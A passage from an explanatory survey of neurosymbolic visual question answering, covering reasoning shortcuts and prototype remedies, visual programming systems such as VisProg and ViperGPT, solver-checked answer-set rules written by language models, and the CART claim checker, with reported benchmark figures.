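The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. How well this works depends on which ones, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found with MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-sum task whose training set contains only some pairs of digits. They tested three ways of combining a network with rules. DeepProbLog uses exact probabilistic logic, Semantic Loss penalises predictions that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic. The scores are F1 for recognising the digits, where 1 is perfect:

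| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| redrawing the image from the concepts | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| encouraging use of all concepts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| labels for every 4 and 9, and encouraging use of all concepts | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| pretraining on one labelled image per digit and altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
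| prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Labelling two of the ten digits achieved little by itself, even though every image of those two digits was labelled. Training a network to redraw the image should discourage it from merging digits, since it cannot redraw both a 3 and a 5 from the same concept. This training cannot prevent the network from swapping two concepts, such as red and blue, because the part that redraws the mugs can learn to paint them red whenever it receives "blue".

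The prototype method was the only one that worked with all three systems. A network $f$ converts each image into a vector, and the prototype $p_c$ for a concept $c$ is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability that a new image $x$ shows $c$ depends on its distance from each prototype:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - p_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - p_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

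If the squared distance from a mug's vector is 1 to the "red" prototype and 4 to the "blue" one, its probability of being red is 0.95. Training on the rules adjusts these same vectors. To swap the colours, the network would have to place most red mugs closer to the labelled blue mug than to the labelled red one, even though they look more like the red one. This protection against swapping depends on images of the same concept forming a cluster.

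On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured geometric shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts from 0.25 to 0.94. Ordinary pretraining on the labelled examples did nearly as well (0.91), probably because the shapes vary little. But every concept needed a labelled example. F1 dropped to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

Real photographs were much harder. BDD-OIA consists of images from a car's camera, labelled with the correct driving action, and the concepts are the reasons for that action. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled the concepts in 126 images, the F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but this gain was only a little over half the variation between runs. The network merged far fewer concepts than before but still recognised them poorly. Marconato and colleagues' overview of remedies includes four that researchers had tried on BDD-OIA, none of which removed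 all the shortcuts.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prototypes but changes how the rules are used in training. Its method, Soft-PNet, first lists concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For each training example, it selects combinations that give the correct answer, scores them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the highest-scoring ones. This avoids designing a new loss function for each task.

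In one of their tests, the model receives a 4 × 4 Sudoku board of handwritten digits and must decide whether it is valid. Consistently renaming the digits never makes a valid board invalid, and this symmetry means the rules fit 24 different ways of matching the handwritten digits to values. An earlier method that searched for valid combinations without prototypes judged 76% of the boards correctly but recognised only 32% of the digits. Soft-PNet, with one labelled image per digit, scored 90% on boards and 99% on digits. The 2025 prototype method did equally well.

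On MNIST-EvenOdd, Soft-PNet recognised 96% of digits, compared with 85% for the 2025 method. But Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for their own version, so this may not be a real improvement. On the coloured shapes, the two methods performed about equally. Galván-López and colleagues leave real images to future work.

### Varied tasks and honest uncertainty

Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks, so that a shortcut has to produce correct answers on all of them. Suppose the model that learned from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second. The shortcut that read 3 + 2 as 1 + 4 now fails, because 3 is larger than 2 but 1 is not larger than 4. However, a shortcut that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets both tasks right on these examples.

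Even if a task requires the product as well as the sum, a network could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because neither depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues miss this when they write that requiring both would leave only the correct reading. Requiring the sum, product and comparison together does leave only that reading. Even a careful designer can easily overlook a symmetry, so an automatic check is useful.

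VQA has an advantage here because a good dataset already asks many kinds of questions about the same concepts, but it is unclear whether that is enough in practice. Marconato and colleagues list multi-task training as successful on digit sums but untested on their other benchmarks. None of the experiments with labels or prototypes above used VQA either. Their high scores come from small digit and shape tasks, which use a fixed rule instead of a new program for each question.

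If some shortcuts remain, a model could at least be uncertain about the affected concepts. In the task with two mugs, the data give no reason to prefer "red" over "blue", so the model should ideally assign 50% to each. Most models can't do this without losing accuracy, because they treat the colours of the two mugs as independent. At 50% for each colour, the mugs would match only half the time, although the model could otherwise answer the question perfectly. Training therefore pushes it to be certain about colours that may be wrong.

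A method called bears trains several perception networks, usually five to ten, and rewards them for learning different concepts. Some might call a mug red and others blue, while all of them answer the question correctly. Their averaged prediction is uncertain about exactly those concepts that the answers do not determine. Readers can use this uncertainty to see which concepts not to trust and which labels would be most useful to collect, but the method does not correct the concepts.

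### What a faithful trace leaves unexplained

Marra and colleagues consider neurosymbolic models interpretable by design as long as the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the neural and symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning. A person can then trace which symbols led to an answer and correct any that are wrong. Marra and colleagues call such explanations faithful to the symbolic computation, but add that these "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its symbols".

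For example, the swapped network's trace for two red mugs is "blue, blue, same colour, yes". The trace accurately records the computation, because the program did receive "blue" twice and compare the two, but it is wrong about the mugs' colour. A user who corrected only the left mug's colour would change the answer from "yes", which is correct, to "no".

A correct symbol does not show how the perception network produced it. If the trace lists a red mug as "red", the network may have responded to its colour, its glossy surface or something else that occurred with redness in training. Marra and colleagues suggest studying the network itself, for instance by identifying the circuits that compute a symbol. Comparing the symbols with annotated images is simpler and would quickly reveal the colour swap. It would reveal a reliance on gloss only if the images included matt red mugs or glossy blue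 ones, and nothing in the trace would indicate that such images were needed.

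## Language models that write programs or checkable claims

Most of the systems described so far learned perception, question parsing or both from VQA data. In 2022 and 2023, two teams tried building systems without that training. A language model writes a program for each question, and ordinary code runs the program, as in NS-VQA. The steps that need the image call vision models that other researchers had already trained for other purposes. Because neither team adjusts these models to improve VQA answers, the models cannot start performing each other's tasks or learn reasoning shortcuts from the answers.

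### Programs written for each question

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, presented the first of these systems, VisProg. Its language model, GPT-3, receives a few questions with handwritten programs, followed by the new question, and continues the text with a new program. For GQA, the two researchers wrote programs for 31 training questions and put a random selection of them in each prompt. GPT-3 does not receive the image. In a slightly simplified version of VisProg's format, the mug question could become:

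```
BOX0 = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='laptop')
IMAGE0 = CropLeft(image=IMAGE, box=BOX0)
RESULT = Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='Is there a red mug?')
```

In VisProg, Loc runs an object detector, CropLeft cuts out the part of the picture to the left of the box, and Vqa passes the crop to ViLT, an ordinary VQA model. An interpreter runs the program's lines in order and assembles pictures of every input and output into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. A reader can use it to check whether the box surrounds the laptop and the crop contains the mug. On a sample of GQA questions, VisProg scored 2.7 points higher than ViLT alone.

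However, the last line uses a neural network, ViLT, for three steps of the original mug program (find, filter and exist), without showing any intermediate results. Gupta and Kembhavi mention that detectors and similar tools could replace ViLT, but they left this for later.

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, used Codex, a language model trained on code, to write unrestricted Python. The prompt describes the available functions, with their inputs, outputs and some examples, but leaves out the code inside them. With these functions, the mug program could be:

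```
def execute_command(image):
    patch = ImagePatch(image)
    laptop = patch.find("laptop")[0]
    for mug in patch.find("mug"):
        if mug.verify_property("mug", "red"):
            if mug.horizontal_center < laptop.horizontal_center:
                return "yes"
    return "no"
```

With invented positions, a run on the desk looks like this:

| Step | What computes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
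| find("laptop") | GLIP, an object detector | one patch, centred at 500 |
| find("mug") | GLIP | two patches, centred at 200 and 800 |
| verify_property("mug", "red"), first mug | X-VLM, which compares images with text | true |
| 200 < 500 | Python | true |
| return | Python | "yes" |

The program stops there without testing the blue mug. ViperGPT scored 48.1% on GQA without training on it. BLIP-2, which ViperGPT can call, scored 44.7%, and LXMERT, which had trained on GQA, scored 60.0%.

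### What the construction guarantees

Surís and colleagues point out that earlier module networks learned modules that were unfaithful to their intended tasks. They write that their own approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

This is true of the execution, and it is an advance on learned modules. The comparison of 200 with 500 did decide the answer. If someone changed the first mug's stored position to 600 during the run, the program would go on to the blue mug, find that it isn't red and return "no", as a reader of the code would predict. A learned module network might not respond to such a change as its labels suggest.

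The guarantee does not cover what the vision models return. Module-wise faithfulness still depends on whether GLIP returns the mugs for find("mug"), which has to be measured. Fixed weights remove one cause of failure, the joint training that let a find module take over the filter step. But the detector can still miss mugs, and X-VLM's score for "red" can still depend partly on gloss.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* tested ViperGPT, with GPT-4o as the programmer, on three artificial tasks for which it wrote correct programs. Accuracy was 96.56% on the easiest version of a task about coloured shapes and 0.04% on the hardest version of a task that involved adding two handwritten numbers, although the code was equally readable in both cases. The paper attributes the difference to the vision models, since the detector worked well on the shapes and badly on the digits.

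How much of the reasoning is visible also depends on which program the language model writes. ViperGPT's find function accepts short noun phrases, so find("red mug") is also legal, and it moves the colour test inside GLIP. A program could even pass the whole mug question to BLIP-2 in one line. Its execution would still be perfectly transparent, but it would contain almost no inference steps to read.

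*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) examined how much of ViperGPT's performance came from BLIP-2, one of its five modules. BLIP-2 alone often outperformed the whole system or accounted for most of its performance, and the study attributes ViperGPT's reported gains over BLIP-2 to selecting modules for each task. However, ViperGPT kept about 84–87% of its performance using only its other modules. Breaking questions down in plain language instead of Python gave comparable results, which suggests that the system's accuracy did not depend on readable code.

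Sometimes the program shown plays no part in the answer. *PropTest* (2024) notes that visual programming systems may fall back on an end-to-end vision-language model when the generated code has syntax errors or crashes. The trace has to record these fallbacks so that readers don't mistake the failed program for the source of the answer.

A program can also run without crashing and still be wrong. In a preliminary evaluation for *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attributed 58% of errors to the program's logic. They then trained one model to locate faults by following the execution step by step and another to repair them, which raised accuracy by up to 3.2%. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) also assesses logic separately when it labels reasoning steps automatically, using one check for the logic of a block of code and another for the values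 that the vision models return.

But the 58% is a share of wrong answers, so it leaves out faulty programs that get the answer right, such as one that looks for any red mug on the desk and ignores the laptop. Counting those requires inspecting the programs behind correct answers too, as Yi and colleagues did when they found that PG+EE often reached correct answers through wrong programs.

### An exact rule and misread objects

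*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* describes VLC, a system in which the language model doesn't write the program because the rule is fixed beforehand. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives a few worked examples and identifies the objects in the image. For a picture of two handwritten numbers, its output might be "640, 280". Software converts the numbers to binary and feeds them to a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT operations that a compiler has built from the written rules of addition. The circuit returns 920 in binary.

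The researchers tested VLC on three tasks: adding two numbers, deciding whether a row of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and deciding whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The images contain three, five or seven objects. For comparison, the researchers also trained the vision-language model directly on answers for the three-object images. The table gives accuracy for three, five and seven objects, in that order.

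| System | Addition | Odd number of ones | Shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| model trained on answers | 79.7, 2.5, 1.4 | 99.8, 46.6, 52.0 | 100.0, 64.3, 57.8 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7, 1.9, 0.0 | 85.7, 45.4, 42.7 | 96.6, 91.2, 84.7 |
| VLC | 54.6, 57.8, 52.1 | 97.4, 72.8, 60.3 | 96.0, 90.0, 92.2 |

On the two yes-or-no tasks, the model trained on answers fell from near-perfect accuracy to little better than guessing when the images contained more objects, so it had evidently not learned the rules. VLC's accuracy fell far less, and since its circuit cannot make a mistake, its errors come from misread objects. Training the vision-language model to name the objects in three-object images raised VLC's accuracy in every column, to 83.8% on seven binary digits and 97.4% on seven shapes.

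The results can also be used to estimate how often VLC answered correctly despite misreading objects. Besides task accuracy, the researchers report concept accuracy, which measures how well the model recognised the objects. The two figures are almost identical on addition, which suggests that an image counts as correctly read only when every object in it is right. If so, the model read 62.4% of the seven-shape images correctly, and the circuit must have answered all of those correctly. VLC answered 92.2% correctly overall, so the other 29.8 percentage points, about a third of its correct answers, came from images in which the model had misread at least one object. After the extra training on object names, that share was about an eighth.

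Correct answers based on a wrong list of objects need not be reasoning shortcuts, which are systematic. If a red square and a blue square already break the rule about colours, the answer is "no" even if the model misidentifies the other five objects. The effect is similar for someone who relies on the trace, though, because the list of objects is wrong even when the rule and the answer are right.

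VLC needs a separate circuit for each rule, and people have to supply the rule. That is practical for three fixed tasks, but in VQA almost every question requires a new combination of operations.

### Rules that a language model writes once

Answer-set programming, a form of logic programming, suits this better, because one set of rules can define every operation and a solver can then run any program built from them. Adapted to the desk, one of the rules that Eiter and colleagues use for CLEVR would be:

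`state(T+1,ID) :- filter_red(T), state(T,ID), has_color(ID,red).`

The part after ":-" is the condition. An object is in the selection after step T if it was there before and is red. A complete set for CLEVR or GQA has about 60 or 70 rules. Writing them takes expertise, and in 2026 Eiter and colleagues tested whether language models could help.

In one experiment, language models had to restore rules deleted from complete rule sets for GQA, CLEVR and a dataset of questions about transit maps. Each test removed every rule that mentions one operation and gave the language model at most ten examples from which to restore it. The solver tries each proposed rule. If the rule has a syntax error or gives the wrong answer, the language model receives the error and revises the rule. The system accepts a rule only if it still answers all the earlier examples correctly. Averaged over the deleted operations,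 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, brought accuracy back to 99.89% on GQA, 100% on CLEVR and 98.45% on the transit maps. Llama 3 70B did much worse on some operations. Without the rules for select, which nearly every GQA question needs, accuracy was 9.60%, and Llama's replacements raised it only to 32.20% on average.

One of the published faulty rules was meant to check whether an object has a given attribute, but it also required the object to be burnt. A person who knows the notation can spot this error at once. If a neural module had learned the same condition, the error would go unnoticed until someone tested the module on images of objects that have the attribute but are not burnt.

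Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, went further by having a language model write the rules starting from an empty file. The model had an hour, a hundred training examples and access to the solver. The researchers scored its rules on 200 new questions, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Author of the rules | CLEVR | GQA | Rules written for GQA |
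|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 343 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 274 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 65 |
| people | 100% | 77.5% | 57 |

GPT-5 lost most of its points on GQA because its rules produced no answer, and it did even worse when it could consult handwritten rules for another dataset. The low score of the handwritten GQA rules is odd, since Eiter and colleagues describe theirs as always correct on correct input. The two studies chose their questions differently and may have scored them differently.

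The scoring was somewhat generous. An answer to an open question counted as correct if it was among those the rules allowed, although the instructions told the models not to exploit this by allowing everything. The length of the rule sets also affects interpretability, since anyone who knows the notation can read a single rule, but working out how 343 of them interact is harder. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with half as many.

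Both studies gave the solver annotated scenes and correct programs, so their scores measure only the rules. A system that applied these rules to photographs would still depend on a vision model to decide which mug is red.

### Claims that software checks along the way

Programs and rules restrict a system to operations that someone has defined. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, kept ordinary written reasoning and added claims that software can check. Their system, CART, trains a vision-language model to write statements such as count(red_objects) = 3 between its sentences. The statements come in 14 kinds, including counts, colours and spatial relations, and the model may write none, one or several after each step. For the mug question it might write:

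`exists(laptop) = True`

`color(mug) = red`

`left_of(mug, laptop) = True`

CART handles each claim as follows:

1. An object detector, Grounding DINO, looks for the objects that the claim names and draws a box around each.
2. A small neural network estimates the probability that the claim is true, partly from the image features inside the boxes. Below 0.85, the claim fails.
3. A logical procedure tests whether the claim is compatible with those already accepted. If the model has written that there are two mugs, it cannot later write that there are three.
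4. If a claim fails either test, CART deletes the text back to the last accepted claim and the model tries again, up to three times.

Cheng and colleagues built 218,000 training examples from GQA, CLEVR and VCR (a dataset of questions about film scenes). They tested CART mainly with LLaVA-NeXT-13B, an open model from 2024.

The main concern behind CART is that an early mistake can make every later step wrong. The snowball rate is the share of first errors that are followed only by further errors, and three annotators measured it by comparing each written step with a correct one. The rate was 0.14 with CART, compared with 0.65 for the same model trained on the same examples but without any checking while it answered. CART also raised accuracy on GQA from 64.8% to 69.4%. Training on the examples had already produced a larger gain of 8.1 points, from the 56.7% that the original model scored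 when it reasoned in writing.

A formula indicates why a few claims can achieve so much. Let γ be the probability that a first error makes a later claim false, and δ the probability that the checker accepts a false claim. If the checks are independent, each later claim misses the error with probability at most q = 1 − γ(1 − δ). If $S_0$ is the snowball rate without checking, $K$ the number of claims after the error, and ε the rate at which errors still snowball after the checker has caught one, then

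$$S \le S_0\, q^K + \varepsilon\,(1 - q^K)$$

On GQA, Cheng and colleagues estimated γ at 0.72, δ at 0.07 and ε at 0.12, which makes q about 0.33. With their $S_0$ of 0.68, taken from the model before they trained it, the bound is about 0.31 for one later claim and 0.14 for three. The match with the measured rate carries less weight because, as they acknowledge, they estimated the inputs from the same questions. If the checks are not independent, the three-claim bound rises to 0.275.

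The paper gives two sizes for the measured subset, 1,000 and 2,000 questions, and two figures for the share of claims that the checker rejected, 14.2% and 28%. The drop from 0.65 to 0.14 is too large for these discrepancies to matter much, but the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

### How independent the checker is

A model that checks its own work tends to repeat its mistakes, so it matters a lot where the checker gets its information. Grounding DINO is a separate model, and on 2,000 hand-labelled cases its box overlapped sufficiently with the right object 89.3% of the time for GQA and CLEVR and 82.7% for VCR. But the small network in step 2 also receives the language model's hidden state at the end of the claim. This vector encodes the claim and everything before it, possibly including whatever led the language model to the error. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the checker is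 therefore only partly independent.

For some claims, the checker seems to depend heavily on the hidden state. When a claim involves two objects, CART averages the image features from both boxes, so left_of(mug, laptop) and left_of(laptop, mug) give the checker the same visual input. The checker can still determine which claim is true if each object's features combine what it is with where it is, but only the hidden state indicates which of the two claims is being checked. Counts raise a similar problem because CART keeps only the best box for each name. The features from one box are weak evidence that there are three red objects, though they may contain some information about the rest of the picture. Accuracy figures for each kind of claim would help clarify how much the checker relies on the hidden state.

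The ablation experiments suggest that much of the benefit didn't require the image. With the contradiction check on and the visual check off, the snowball rate was 0.31 and GQA accuracy was 66.4%. With both checks on but no backtracking, the rate was 0.52, so detecting an error helps little if the model continues reasoning from it.

An accepted claim is good evidence about the picture, since the checker accepted only about 7% of false claims on GQA. It is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer, because the model still has the whole image when it writes its conclusion and nothing in CART makes the conclusion depend on the claims. In ViperGPT, by contrast, the stored values determine what the code returns, but nobody has checked them against the image.

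### Current models without a program

The vision-language models that now answer most visual questions have no program, and they need not write any steps. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, tested five open ones on questions whose parts they could examine separately. Each model had to extract the relevant facts from the image, then answer from the correct facts without the image, and finally answer directly from the image. On CLEVR scenes, the questions ask the model to compare, add or subtract two counts, as in "How many more mugs than laptops are there?" They ran two of the models on these scenes:

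| Model | Extracts both counts | Answers from correct counts | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 94.5% | 37.5% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9% | 99.0% | 32.4% |

Even when a model could do both parts of a question, it got the direct answer wrong more than half the time (54.2% for Qwen and 57.7% for Molmo). Molmo also answered more questions correctly than it could extract the counts for, so it must have answered some correctly without reporting correct counts. On comparison questions, a guess is often right.

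These models are small, so their failure rates should not be assumed to apply to the largest multimodal models of late 2026, which are much more capable. The weakness is also easy to fix with training. After training on the answers to similar questions, Qwen scored 93.7% and Molmo 87.7%. Training them to write the two counts before the answer raised the scores only slightly, to 95.4% and 92.0%. For questions about charts, training models to write the facts first helped more, adding 5.9 to 13.9 points over training on answers alone.

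Prompting for written steps is less dependable without such training. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.65% on the chart questions when answering directly and 66.67% when prompted to state the facts first. On the original ChartQA benchmark, its accuracy fell from 86.68% to 78.64% with step-by-step reasoning and to 75.12% with its built-in thinking mode.

Wang and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the written facts affect the answer. They trained some versions of the model to write the facts before the answer and others to write the same facts after it. On the chart questions, the versions that wrote the facts first were at least 6 points more accurate. Since both kinds had learned to state the same facts, the most likely explanation is that the trained models use what they have just written.

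An answer can follow from the facts a model writes down and be correct even when one of those facts is false, much as in VLC's seven-shape images. Between 2.7% and 6.3% of correct answers on charts came with at least one wrong fact, as did between 6.9% and 18.2% on a set of more varied tasks. In one example, the model had to say which of three groups was the middle one by size. It miscounted one group, but the order of the groups didn't change, so its answer was still correct.

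A more direct test would edit a fact after the model has written it, such as changing two mugs to three, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Liu and colleagues' 2025 test with errors in the written reasoning came close to this. *CodeV* (2025) scores models on whether the regions they crop contain the object in question and whether the final answer is correct, but a model can meet both criteria without using the crop to reach its answer.
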